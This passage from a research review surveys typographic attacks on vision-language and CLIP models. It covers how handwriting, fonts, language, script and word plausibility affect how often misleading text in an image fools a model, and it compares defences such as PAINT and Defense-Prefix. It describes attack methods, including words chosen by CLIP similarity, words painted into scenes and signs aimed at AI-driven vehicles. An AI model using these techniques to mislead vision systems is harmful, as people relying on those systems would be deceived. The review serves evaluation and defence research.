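| ViT-B-32 | 7 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
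| ViT-B-16 | 14 | 39.7 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| ViT-L-14 | 16 | 40.1 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| ViT-L-14-336 | 24 | 33.9 | 26.4 | 7.4 |

The gap between Roboto and handwriting narrows as the encoder divides the picture into smaller patches, mostly because handwriting misleads the model more often. Roboto already misled the model with the largest patches on two thirds of the pictures. OpenAI's ResNets, an older design that doesn't cut images into patches, show the same trend. Their gap falls from 14.2 points for RN50, which takes images 224 pixels wide, to 0.3 for RN50x64, which takes images 448 pixels wide.

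The trend is weaker in models trained on other data. For LAION-2B, the gap is 18.5 points for ViT-B-32, 16.9 for ViT-B-16 and 14.3 for ViT-L-14. For the 400-million-image version of MetaCLIP, the gaps are 21.0, 23.3 and 18.1 points, in the same order. Without a transcription test, it is also unclear whether the models with larger patches misread the handwriting.

#### What else changed besides the handwriting

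SynthSCAM keeps the note, the object and the ink colour the same, and Westerhoff and colleagues chose a single font for simplicity. But retyping a word changes the texture of its strokes as well as the shapes of its letters. Pen strokes vary in thickness and darkness, are blurred by the camera and follow the tilt of the paper, while software letters are uniform. The description of SynthSCAM covers ink colour but not the height or thickness of the letters, so the typed words may also be larger or bolder than the originals.

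The ten-point gap for contrastive models therefore combines the effects of handwriting, overlaying the text and possibly size. Two more versions of each photograph would help separate these effects. One would be a new photograph of the object with the word printed on paper and stuck to it. For the other, software would paste a scan of the handwriting onto the blank note.

A single font also can't show how much fonts differ from one another. The gap might be smaller with a thin or decorative typeface.

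### Photographed labels before SCAM

Researchers had photographed real labels before SCAM, mostly to test ways of making CLIP more resistant to misleading text. Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) distinguished text rendered by software from text "in the wild", such as a signboard in a photograph, and took 180 photographs covering 20 objects and 8 misleading words. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, took 110 photographs of objects with notes on them, including one of a cat with a pink note reading "dog".

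In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) introduced a larger set, RTA-100, with 1,000 photographs in 100 categories. They took the photographs with an iPhone from between 10 centimetres and 2 metres away. They chose the lettering at random from normal, bold and italic, the tag colour from four options and the pen colour from another four. This variety makes the set more realistic, but they report accuracy only for the whole set, so their results don't show whether bold lettering misleads CLIP more often than normal lettering.

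All three groups trained their defences on pictures with text added by software, then tested them on photographed labels, so the results show how well defences learned from overlaid text work on real writing. PAINT, a method by Ilharco and colleagues, trains a copy of CLIP on pictures with wrong class names pasted on, then takes a weighted average of the copy and the original. This raised a ViT-L/14 model's accuracy on the 110 real photographs by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The classes in the photographs were not included in this training.

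Azuma and Matsui compared the three defences on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Materzyńska's method passes CLIP's features through a matrix that removes most of the information about spelling. Azuma and Matsui's own method, Defense-Prefix, leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned word before each class name in the captions. The table gives average accuracy on ten ordinary image collections, on the same ten with misleading print pasted on, and on the three photographed sets.

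| Correct answers (%) | No misleading text | Pasted print | Photographed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Materzyńska's method | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The last two columns use different pictures and different lists of candidate answers, so their levels aren't comparable, but the order of the defences is more informative. PAINT was the best of the three on pasted print and the worst on photographed labels, so a developer who tested only on pasted print would have picked the least effective defence for photographed labels. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their method works better when the appearance of text changes.

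### Whether pasted text can stand in for real notes

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are as effective as real ones and can reliably replace them in research. Others have relied on this claim, including Iranmanesh and Liu, who cite it as a reason for using printed stickers in their simulated homes.

The claim holds up well for comparing models. The same three models are the most resistant, in the same order, with handwriting and with Roboto, and the same model is the weakest with both. The main exception is Gemma 3 12B, which is second from last with handwriting but ties with Gemma 3 4B for eighth place with Roboto.

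Whether typed words have as large an effect as handwritten ones depends on the kind of model. The 12 assistants that Westerhoff and colleagues tested averaged 72.0% accuracy on SCAM's handwriting and 74.4% when it was replaced with Roboto type. They averaged 72.7% and 70.3% on two older sets of photographs, PAINT and RTA-100, so replacing the handwriting made about as much difference as switching to another set of photographs. For contrastive models, typed words exaggerate the effect. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 scored between 51% and 61% on the three photographed sets, but 34% with Roboto.

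The claim is weakest for predicting outcomes on single pictures and for testing defences. Assistants' outcomes differed between handwriting and Roboto on about one picture in five, and the three CLIP defences ranked differently on pasted and photographed text. Claims about real notes that depend on single-picture predictions or defence tests therefore need photographs of real notes.

### Words painted into the scene

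SCAM's comparison does not show whether a word has more effect when it looks like part of the scene. Cao and colleagues tested this with SceneTAP, a system in which GPT-4o chooses a misleading word and a place for it, such as the wall above a freezer. An image generator then paints the word onto that surface to match the surroundings. They compared these images with ones that had ordinary print pasted in the centre or margin.

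| Average success rate (%) | No added text | Pasted in centre | Pasted in margin | Painted into scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | 12.4 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 44.3 |
| Open questions | 47.2 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 62.1 |

The averages cover GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. The rate for pictures without added text is far above zero, which suggests that it includes ordinary mistakes. The table is therefore better read as showing how many errors the text added than how often the models followed it. Painted words caused more errors than pasted ones in nearly every comparison. One exception was when LLaVA-1.5 named objects, where the error rate was 43.8% with words pasted in the centre and 39.4% with painted words.

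However, the placement of the words changed as well as their appearance, and on open questions the wording could differ too. In one further test on LLaVA, the researchers kept the words and their positions the same and changed only whether software pasted them on or the generator painted them in. Painting them in raised the success rate, although Cao and colleagues had warned that making text look natural might weaken its effect.

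This is the best evidence so far that text which fits the scene misleads a model more than pasted text, but it comes from one older assistant. The generator also chooses the lettering and redraws the area around the word, so the painted words may have differed from the pasted ones in size, contrast or thickness. Cao and colleagues also printed some of the words, put them in real scenes and photographed them, and these photographs misled assistants too. They report only four such cases, too few to estimate how often printed scene text misleads assistants.

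### Whether models can identify the lettering

Lettering style could affect a model's answer in two ways. Some styles may be easier to read or more noticeable than others. A model may also recognise the style and treat the words accordingly, for example by giving more weight to bold print or less to a casual scrawl.

*Reading ≠ Seeing*, published in March 2026, describes a test of this called FontBench. The researchers used software to render 250 short texts in 26 fonts, eight sizes, four styles (regular, bold, italic and bold italic) and eight colours. They asked 15 models a multiple-choice question about each property, with four options, so guessing would score 25%. All the text had a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Results for five of the models were:

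| Correct answers (%) | Font family | Size | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.4 | 37.2 | 26.0 | 100.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 26.0 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 models identified the colour at least 89% of the time. Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V scored close to chance on all four properties. No model scored above 33.6% on style, and the models whose errors the researchers examined called 67% to 80% of the texts regular, whatever their true style. Accuracy on font family fell between the two. Models could easily tell a serif font from a monospaced one, in which every letter has the same width, but not Arial from Helvetica.

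Models that can't tell bold from regular text are unlikely to treat bold words as emphasised. If a bold warning misleads them more often than a regular one, this is more likely because thicker strokes are easier to read or stand out more. By the same reasoning, replacing Roboto with a similar plain font in SynthSCAM would probably change little.

Lettering may still affect answers, because, as with text size, a model can be sensitive to a property that it can't name. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 synthetic questions about lettering, its score on font family rose from 36.8% to 52.8%. They take this as a sign that the vision encoder already represented differences between fonts but the model had not learned to report them. The score on style rose only from 28.8% to 30.4%, and they suggest that current encoders may not be able to compare a stroke's thickness with what is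 normal for its font.

FontBench doesn't include handwriting. A handwritten note differs from Roboto much more than Arial differs from Helvetica, so current models can probably tell handwriting from print. None of these studies tests whether models then give more weight to one than the other.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* also tests the models on an older set of 15 fonts, in which some of the texts spell out the name of a font other than the one they are printed in. On these texts, every Qwen model fell to 6.7%, which is chance. The paper attributes this to the models answering with the font name they read, though a count of how often they gave that name would be stronger evidence. If the explanation is right, models can answer from what a word says instead of how its letters look, just as they can answer from a word instead of the object beside it.

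## Language and script

Changing the font of a misleading word leaves its spelling and meaning alone. Translating the word keeps only the meaning. Take a photograph of a dog with one word written on it, which could be "cat", "gato" (Spanish and Portuguese), "猫" (Chinese and Japanese) or "kissa" (Finnish). All four mean cat, but they could mislead a model to different degrees for four reasons:

- The script may change, and the model may read some scripts worse than others. A script is a set of characters, such as the Latin alphabet, that many languages can share.
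- The language changes, and the model may link the Finnish word to cats less strongly than the English one.
- The word may no longer match the language of the question.
- The script and language suggest where someone took the picture, which matters if the question depends on the place.

All three translations change the language and break the match with an English question, but only "猫" changes the script.

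### How well models read each script

*GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tests how well models transcribe text in many languages and scripts. It compares results by language for the four scripts with the most languages in the test: Latin, Devanagari (used for Hindi), Arabic and Cyrillic. Models' median accuracy on Latin-script languages was typically above 90%, though accuracy on some was far lower. Arabic script had the worst results, with low medians for most models and large gaps between languages. Even the more consistent models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed on some languages.

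Kazakh helps to separate the effects of script and language because people write it in Cyrillic, Latin and Arabic letters. According to *KazakhOCR* (2026), multimodal assistants read it much worse in Latin and Arabic script than in Cyrillic. The Latin result is surprising because models read most other languages in that script well. Evidently, a model needs to have seen a language written in a particular script, as well as knowing the script itself. *KazakhOCR* also suggests that when models misread such text, they may fill in words and characters from the language they take it to be. If so, a model that misreads a sign could give an answer influenced by words that aren't on it.

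Chinese characters may also need more pixels than Latin letters. The character "猫" has eleven strokes in one square, so a model that can read "cat" at a given height may not be able to read "猫" at the same height. Vohra and Xu measured readable size with Latin capitals, so their figures may not apply to Chinese. Large Chinese text is not especially difficult for models, and 14 of the 15 models in *Reading ≠ Seeing* were better at identifying the look of lettering in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text than in Latin text.

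### How strongly a word brings its object to mind

A model could transcribe "kissa" perfectly and still not connect it with cats. To measure this kind of link, de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, used versions of CLIP that accept text in many languages. They found the part of each image that the model associated with a concept, such as an object's name, and repeated this in 13 languages for 11 concepts and 210 images. They then compared each region with the one for the English word:

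overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

The overlap with English was lower for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish than for languages with more training text. The gap was 0.114 with a small vision encoder and 0.143 with one about seven times larger. Each model used the same vision encoder for every language, so the difference must come from the text encoder. However, the overlap does not measure correctness, and the words were in the text input, not in the picture.

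The amount of training data also seems to matter more than a language's resemblance to English. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tests whether models can match text to the right picture, with 953 examples per language. Scores were lowest for Azerbaijani, the tested language with the least available text. Performance correlated less strongly with similarity to English (0.46) than with two rough measures of training data. However, models that use SigLIP 2's text encoder did poorly on Japanese, for which text is plentiful.

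These results are only a rough guide to written words in pictures. An assistant's language model supplies much of its knowledge of Spanish or Finnish, so if that knowledge is weak, a word on a sign would probably have less effect as well. In a contrastive model, the vision encoder processes the written word, and it may have learned the meaning of very few foreign words.

### The language of the question

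*MInfoVisQA* (2026) tests models on charts, tables and other information-rich pictures, and compares pictures whose text is in the language of the question with pictures whose text is in another language. The results for the assistant MiniMax-M3 were:

| Correct answers (%) | Same language | Different language | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 77.3 | 62.5 | 14.8 |
| Chinese questions | 67.2 | 61.5 | 5.7 |

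GPT-5.6-Luna also lost more on English questions (6.4 points) than on Chinese ones (0.5) when the picture was in another language. MiniMax-M3 scored nearly the same on English and Chinese questions about pictures in another language, so its two drops differ mostly because it scored high on English questions about English pictures. The paper calls these contrasts descriptive because the English and Chinese tests leave out different pictures. The text in these pictures is evidence the model needs to answer. Misleading text in another language might lose influence for the same reason that helpful text does, but *MInfoVisQA* does not test this.

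*Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025) offers a less direct comparison. Models judged the stance of tweets with attached images, and the language of the tweets changed while the images stayed the same. When the researchers blacked out the writing in the images, Llama-Vision's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.441 to 0.376 with English tweets and from 0.349 to 0.311 with Hindi ones.

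These figures suggest that Llama-Vision relied less on the writing when the tweet was in Hindi, because the loss was smaller, both in absolute terms and as a share of the starting score (11% against 15%). The paper cites them as a sign of the opposite. If most of the writing was in English, the smaller loss would fit the idea that text has more influence when its language matches the rest of the input. But the Hindi score was lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

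### Script as a clue to place

A shop sign in Thai is evidence that a photograph comes from Thailand, even for someone who cannot read it. Li and colleagues asked models where photographs were taken. They count local scripts among the clues that point to a region but not to a particular place. In 75.3% of their scenes, the most specific text was a regional clue.

Unrelated signs added 959 kilometres to the models' average error, against 1,577 for signs naming a wrong place, but some of the 959 may be due to the language or script of the signs. The paper's main text describes the unrelated signs as readable text with no designated place. However, Li and colleagues told the model that wrote the replacements to put the unrelated ones in a different language or script, and to keep the original script where possible for the others. A sign in Virginia could therefore have become a Thai sign about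 shoes, which names no place but still suggests Thailand.

The 959 kilometres therefore include the effects of both irrelevant words and a foreign script. Subtracting 959 from 1,577 leaves 618 kilometres, which looks like the extra harm from naming a wrong place. If the foreign script misled the models about the region, the true figure is larger. If the models could not read some scripts and ignored those signs, it may be smaller, because irrelevant words in a familiar script might have done more harm.

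The paper's other results give some support to the idea that the foreign script misled the models. Li and colleagues also score each guess by how close it is to the right place, with 100% for an exact answer and 50% for one about 138 kilometres away. The average score across the 20 models was 37.7% with the text removed, 30.7% with unrelated signs that named no place, and 29.9% with signs naming a wrong place. The unrelated signs therefore lowered the score about nine tenths as much as the signs naming a wrong place. Image editing alone does not explain the drop, since signs that suited the location went through the same editing and raised the score to 44.4%.

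On street views from China, 10 of the 20 models scored lower with unrelated signs than with signs naming a wrong place. On IM2GPS3K, a collection of web photographs, only two did. This may be because a wrong place name could still be in Chinese characters, a clue that the street is in China, while an unrelated sign in another script would remove that clue. The paper does not report the script of each sign, so this is a guess.

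Two more versions of each scene would separate the effect of a sign's meaning from the effect of its script and language. If the original sign in Virginia read "BAKERY", one version could read "PLUMBER", which has a different meaning in the same script, and the other could read "パン屋", which is Japanese for "bakery".

### Direct tests of misleading words

There is very little direct evidence on how the language of text in an image affects models' answers. The misleading words in SCAM are all in English, a limitation that Westerhoff and colleagues acknowledge, so the dataset does not test whether a word's language affects how easily it misleads a model. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) lists foreign text among the variants considered for attacks on CLIP but gives no separate result for it.

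They do give two isolated examples that suggest spelling matters to CLIP. When they wrote "beetle" on a picture of an apple, CLIP chose "bee", the nearest name on its list of classes. When they changed "Granny" to "Grannie" in another label, CLIP again classified the picture by what it showed. A foreign word might therefore mislead CLIP only when it looks like the English one, as the Dutch "kat" does.

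Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) report in *CHAI* that deceptive signs aimed at AI-controlled drones and vehicles worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, although the signs gave commands instead of naming things.

No published experiment found so far has tested one assistant with the same misleading name in several languages, or compared English with Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese or Korean in photographs where the written word contradicts an object.

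### A dog labelled "cat" in four languages

Suppose someone shows an assistant the photograph of the dog and asks in English, "What animal is this?" The table shows how often each word should determine the assistant's answer if only one of the four changes mattered.

| If only this mattered | "cat" | "gato" | "猫" | "kissa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the script | often | often | less often, if the model reads Chinese worse | often |
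| Link between the word and cats | most often | often | often | least often |
| Match with the question | often | rarely | rarely | rarely |
| Clue to place | no difference | no difference | no difference | no difference |

The most informative comparison is between the Chinese "猫" and the Finnish "kissa", which both mean "cat". Finnish uses familiar letters, but models have far less Finnish text than Chinese text to learn from. "Kissa" should therefore mislead the model more often if the main obstacle is reading the script, and "猫" should if it is a weak link between the word and the object. Comparing "cat" with "gato" is less informative because "cat" both has the stronger link to the object and matches the language of the question.

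Some of these words are also ambiguous. "Kissa" means "to pee" in colloquial Swedish, so a model could read every letter correctly and still not interpret the word as "cat". The ambiguity of "猫" matters little here because it means "cat" in both Chinese and Japanese.

The script should matter more if the question is "Where was this photograph taken?" A model that uses the word as a clue to location would shift its answer towards Finland for "kissa" and East Asia for "猫", although neither word names a place.

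The question format could also affect the result. If the question lists "dog" and "cat" as options, an English label has the same spelling as one of them, and that match alone could make the model more likely to follow the label. An open question avoids this, but the experimenter must then count "gato" or "猫" as following the label if the model replies in another language.

### An experiment that could separate the four

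A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could measure these effects separately. The experimenter would take 200 photographs of common objects, each beside a blank note, and use software to write a wrong name on the note in English, Spanish, Finnish, Chinese and Serbian. Serbian is useful because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. "Mačka" and "мачка" are the same word for cat, so a difference in their effects would come from the script.

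This gives six written forms of each wrong name. The experimenter would also write an unrelated word in the same six forms, to measure how much foreign text disturbs the answer regardless of its meaning. With the blank note, each photograph has 13 versions. Asking about each version in all five languages takes 65 questions per photograph, or 13,000 per model. All the words should have the same height and contrast and use a font family that covers all the scripts.

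The language of the question would show how much a match matters. Here are invented text-following rates for two of the words:

| Answers that follow the word (%) | English question | Spanish question |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 40 | 30 |
| "gato" | 24 | 34 |

Each word wins 10 points more often when the question is in its own language, so the effect of the match is

½ × [(40 − 30) + (34 − 24)] = 10 points

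Averaged over both questions, "cat" wins 35% of the time and "gato" 29%. This 6-point difference does not depend on whether the word matches the question. The two words share a script, so if the model reads both equally well, the difference probably arises because it associates the English word more strongly with cats.

To check whether the model can read the words, the experimenter would ask it to transcribe each one in a separate conversation. If the model's answer followed "猫" on 12 of the 200 photographs but the model could transcribe the word on only 40, the low rate would be weak evidence of how it treats Chinese words it can read. The experimenter would also ask where each photograph was taken, and use plain indoor backgrounds so that the writing is the only clue to the place.

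## Semantic plausibility of the written word

Researchers generally expect a plausible word to mislead a model more often than an implausible word in the same language. However, "plausible" can refer to four different properties, which experimenters can measure separately.

- Similarity in meaning is how close the word is to the depicted object. "Wolf" is close to a husky and "taxi" is not. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between a model's features for the word and its features for the picture or for the object's name.
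- Fit with the setting is how normal it would be to find that writing in that place, such as a price tag in a shop. Counting how often the word appears in photographs of similar places would measure it.
- A possible answer is a word of the kind that the question asks for. "Wolf" is a possible answer to "What animal is this?", and "Tuesday" is not.
- An offered option is a word on the list from which the model must choose.

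Suppose a husky sits in a pet shop under a sign with one word on it. The question is "What animal is this?", and the experimenter offers the options "husky" and "taxi". Four different signs would then have these properties:

| Word on the sign | Similar to a husky | Fits a pet shop | Possible answer | Offered option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | yes | no | yes | no |
| hamster | partly | yes | yes | no |
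| sale | no | yes | no | no |
| taxi | no | no | no | yes |

If "wolf" misled a model more often than "sale" did, the reason could be that wolves look like huskies or just that a wolf is an animal. SCAM also offers unrelated words, though "taxi" may look like an odd choice here.

### What a random word leaves out

Cheng and colleagues picked the wrong answers in TypoD at random. Every word was a possible answer to its question and one of the options, but its similarity to the right answer varied by chance. In the questions about colour, any wrong answer was another colour and so always fairly close to the right one. In the questions about objects, the word could name something similar to the object or something as different from it as a taxi is from a husky.

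TypoD's averages therefore mix close and remote words in unknown proportions. They may understate the effect of a word chosen to confuse, and they are weak evidence about ordinary signs, which people don't put up at random. TypoD also lacks words that could not be answers, like the "piano basket" that Lee and colleagues printed on pictures for AI-image detectors, so its results can't separate the damage from naming an answer from the damage from adding any writing at all.

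### Words chosen to resemble the object

In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the largest set of pictures with deliberately confusing words by printing a wrong class name at a random place on each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. All the photographs of a class got the same word, the name of the class that CLIP seemed most likely to confuse with it. To find that class, they ran one of OpenAI's CLIP models on 1% of the photographs and counted its mistakes. If they found no mistakes for a class, they used the class whose name was closest in CLIP's text features. The 1% sample had only 500 photographs for 1,000 classes, so at least half of the words must have been chosen by name similarity alone.

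A CLIP model that Cao and colleagues trained got 68.66% of the ordinary photographs right and 35.73% of the altered ones. They didn't test random words on the same photographs, so the result doesn't show how much of the 33-point loss came from the choice of word.

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, compared chosen words with random ones. They imagined an attacker who must alter many pictures without repeating a word, because repetition would look suspicious. They took 579 ImageNet photographs that CLIP had classified correctly without the words and matched them with 579 one-word class names, either at random or by giving each photograph the unused word with the highest cosine similarity to it in CLIP's features. They repeated the test on five sets.

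Choosing words by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over choosing them at random. It is unclear from the paper's text whether this means 21 percentage points or a rate 1.21 times as high. Any wrong answer counted as a success, whether or not it was the written word. With similar words, a larger share of the wrong answers were the written word itself.

This result partly follows from how CLIP works, because Wang and colleagues picked each word by the same measure that CLIP uses to pick its answer. Each printed word therefore named a class that already scored close to the top. That measure isn't the same as similarity in meaning. "Lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, worked on a dragonfly and "ballplayer" worked on a baseball, but "sidewinder", a snake, also worked on a pizza.

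A better test is whether words chosen with CLIP also mislead a different kind of model. Wang and colleagues printed them above the pictures, where they covered nothing, and had the assistant InstructBLIP choose between the true name and the printed one. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and similar words lowered it from 63% to 39%. Every wrong answer was the printed word, so InstructBLIP chose that word for 51% of the pictures with random words and 61% with similar ones. The difference shows that similarity matters beyond the model used to measure it, although InstructBLIP's vision encoder resembles CLIP's and was trained on much of the same data.

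#### Letting a model choose the word

Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, asked models themselves for confusing words. They used five collections in which every picture belongs to one broad kind: pet breeds, car models, flowers, aircraft and food. The text went into white margins above and below each picture. They tried several ways of choosing it, including these:

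- a random class from the same collection
- the class closest to the picture according to LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, which is a CLIP model
- the class that LLaVA-1.5 named when they asked which one was most similar
- a class that GPT-4V suggested, along with a sentence to make it more convincing

The options always included the right answer and the wrong classes produced by all the methods. The list was therefore the same whichever word was in the picture, so the differences between methods can't come from the options.

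| Correct answers (%) | No text | Random class | Closest to CLIP | LLaVA's choice | GPT-4V's choice and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 38.9 | 50.9 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT4-2 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Average | 52.9 | 36.4 | 25.9 | 27.9 | 19.7 |

The class closest by CLIP similarity lowered average accuracy by 10.5 points more than a random class did. The paper gives the advantage of GPT-4V's choice over a random class as 15% in one place and 18% in another, while the averages in its table differ by 16.7 points. The GPT-4V comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the added sentence also puts more text in the image.

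Even the random class was fairly similar to the true one here, since a golden retriever got the name of another pet breed. In Wang and colleagues' test, a random word could be anything from a bird to a vehicle. The random baselines differ between the studies, so the gaps over random aren't directly comparable.

### Words that don't name an answer

Similarity may matter less than whether the word answers the question at all. The experiments behind *QuISE*, which is a defence that rewrites the text in a picture before an assistant answers, come closest to separating the two. The researchers took 1,810 pairs of pictures and questions from SCAM and SceneTAP and replaced the misleading word with each of four kinds of word:

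| | The picture supports the word | The picture doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answer | an answer that suits the picture without copying the right one | a wrong answer of the same kind |
| Not a possible answer | something visible that the question doesn't ask about | an unrelated abstract word |

They also removed the answer options, so no word had the advantage of being listed. Two assistants, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, answered the questions. When the word wasn't a possible answer, it hardly mattered whether it matched the picture. With unrelated abstract words, accuracy was close to its level without any misleading text, and 8.4 and 6.0 points higher than with the original words. Being a possible answer is evidently a large part of what makes a word misleading.

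Among written words that were possible answers, those the picture supported left accuracy 10.3 and 11.7 points higher than those it didn't. This may not mean that plausible words mislead less, because the experiment measured accuracy and not how often the models followed the word. Some of the difference could come from models repeating a supported word and being marked correct, which can't happen with an unsupported word.

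*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) shows that a word can mislead a model without naming any of the available answers. The researchers collected text and logos from web images and removed any text that spelled out a class name. They pasted the remaining text and logos onto pictures and recorded which ones pushed models towards a particular class. The tasks were to judge a person's gender, age or smile, or to name an aircraft model or a country. The researchers then tested the most effective text and logos on new pictures. They discarded any picture that the model got wrong when a mask covered the same spot, so blocking part of the view can't explain the results.

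The text that worked falls roughly into three groups. Some was a misspelling of the class name, such as "senors" for "senior". Some was associated with the class, such as "Retirement" for "senior" and "K-POP" for South Korea. Some had a link to the class that is hard to see, such as "VS" for brown hair. The word "meow", which often made CLIP classify a photograph as a Siamese cat, belongs in the second group.

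Success rates reached 90% on some models, but Qraitem and colleagues had selected the text because it worked, so an arbitrary word that names no class would have far less effect. CLIP was more vulnerable than SigLIP or LLaVA. The effect was larger for questions about people than for questions about aircraft and countries, which they attribute to how often text appears with people in web images. Another possible reason is that questions about gender and smiling have only two possible answers, so any wrong answer is the target.

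These results mean that a word can influence which option a model chooses without being an option itself. They don't show how much being an option adds to a word's influence, because Qraitem and colleagues' 2024 study offered every misleading word as an option and the *QuISE* experiment offered none. No study seems to have asked the same question with and without the misleading word among the options.

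### Fit with the setting

There is the least evidence on how a word's fit with the setting affects answers. The *QuISE* experiment compared words that matched the picture with words that didn't, but its matching words named visible things, which aren't always words people would write there. In a shop, "shelf" could count as a match although nobody would write it on a sign, while a price would be expected on a tag but doesn't name a visible object. Studies of street signs, covered in a later section, compare compatible, unrelated and conflicting signs, but for questions about where a photograph was taken.

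SceneTAP's painted words probably fitted their settings better than most, but they also differed from the pasted ones in other ways, so their higher success rates can't be attributed to better fit.

Qraitem and colleagues' 2024 study tests plausibility more indirectly, using sentences that argue for a wrong answer. For a picture of an old Volkswagen, one sentence claimed that the car was an Audi and explained its look as an old design reworked for the present, a reason that suits the picture. The researchers compared such sentences with the class name alone and with sentences written for other pictures. The picture's own sentence lowered accuracy most for every model. A sentence from another picture lowered accuracy more than the class name alone for three of the models, but not for GPT-4V. Those three older open models were apparently more easily led by extra text of any kind, while GPT-4V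 was sensitive to whether the text made sense.

### Picture–word interference in people

Psychologists have studied a similar conflict in people since the 1970s. In the picture–word interference task, a person names a picture aloud as fast as possible and ignores a word printed on it. It resembles the Stroop task, with a picture in place of the ink colour. The images look much like TypoD's. *Behavioral and EEG evidence for inter-individual variability in late encoding stages* (2020), for example, used a picture of a banana with the German word for "apricot" or "match" on it in white letters, or a row of Xs.

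According to *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020), people usually name a picture fastest when the word shown with it is the picture's own name. They are slower with a row of Xs, slower again with an unrelated word such as "match", and slowest with a word from the same category as the picture, such as "apricot".

Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues (2020), in *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?*, analyzed 162 studies in which the word and the picture appeared at about the same time. They estimated that words from the same category slowed people's naming of the picture by 21 milliseconds more than unrelated words. Under their statistical model, the true difference has a 95% probability of being between 18 and 24 milliseconds. Average naming times with unrelated words ranged from 570 to 1,344 milliseconds, so the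 delay was about 2% to 4%. The effect almost disappeared when the word appeared 200 milliseconds or more before or after the picture.

These studies also bear on whether it matters if the printed word is one of the offered answers. In 31 of them, the printed words were also names of other pictures in the experiment, so participants might have to give them as responses, while in the other 131 they were not. The estimated difference in interference between the two groups was 2 milliseconds, with an interval from about 7 milliseconds in one direction to 10 in the other, so the analysis found no clear effect.

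The word's frequency also matters. *When words collide* (Bürki, Alario and Vasishth, 2020) estimated from 35 datasets that people named pictures about 4 milliseconds faster (interval 2 to 6) for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the printed word's frequency, so rare words interfere more for people. Common words might interfere more for a model, which has seen more examples of them and may connect them more strongly with their objects. None of the word-selection studies sorts its words by frequency.

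#### Where the comparison with models holds

In both people and models, a printed word from the same category as the pictured object interferes more than an unrelated word. One explanation of the human effect also carries over well to models. It is that seeing a dog makes the names of other animals slightly more available, so a printed "cat" interferes more than a printed "chair". A rival explanation is that people prepare to say the printed word and take longer to discard it when it would have been a sensible answer.

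Associated words, such as "cheese" on a picture of a mouse, affect people and models differently. They tend to speed up naming in people, although not every study finds this. But they can mislead models, and CLIP called a baseball a ballplayer when the word "ballplayer" was on it. A word can also mislead a model when it is only associated with the wrong answer, as when "Retirement" pushed models towards "senior".

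The measurements differ more fundamentally. Where Bürki and colleagues had the original data, they removed wrong responses before estimating the delay, as the original studies had done. The 21 milliseconds therefore describe cases in which the person answered correctly despite the word. The studies of models count the cases in which the word replaced the right answer, and the human results can't predict how often a plausible word would do that. The logit difference that the SceneTAP researchers measured in LLaVA would be a closer counterpart to a delay.

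### Whether a more plausible word wins more often

For similarity in meaning, the case that a plausible word wins more often rests on four premises:

1. A picture gives a model some support for wrong answers as well as the right one, and more for those that resemble the object.
2. A written word adds support for the answer that it names.
3. The amount it adds is the same for every word.
4. The model gives the answer with the most support.

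A written word that is close in meaning to the correct answer therefore needs less added support to replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture gives "husky" 10 units of support, "wolf" 7 and "taxi" 1. If writing a word on the picture adds 2 units to that word, the model still answers "husky". If it adds 5, "wolf" replaces "husky" with 12 units, but "taxi" reaches only 6. If it adds 12, either word replaces "husky". So similarity should matter most for models on which writing has a moderate effect.

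The 2024 results from Qraitem and colleagues fit this pattern. These are the points of accuracy that each model lost:

| | Random class | Class closest to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4V | 6.7 | 33.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 33.4 | 39.6 |

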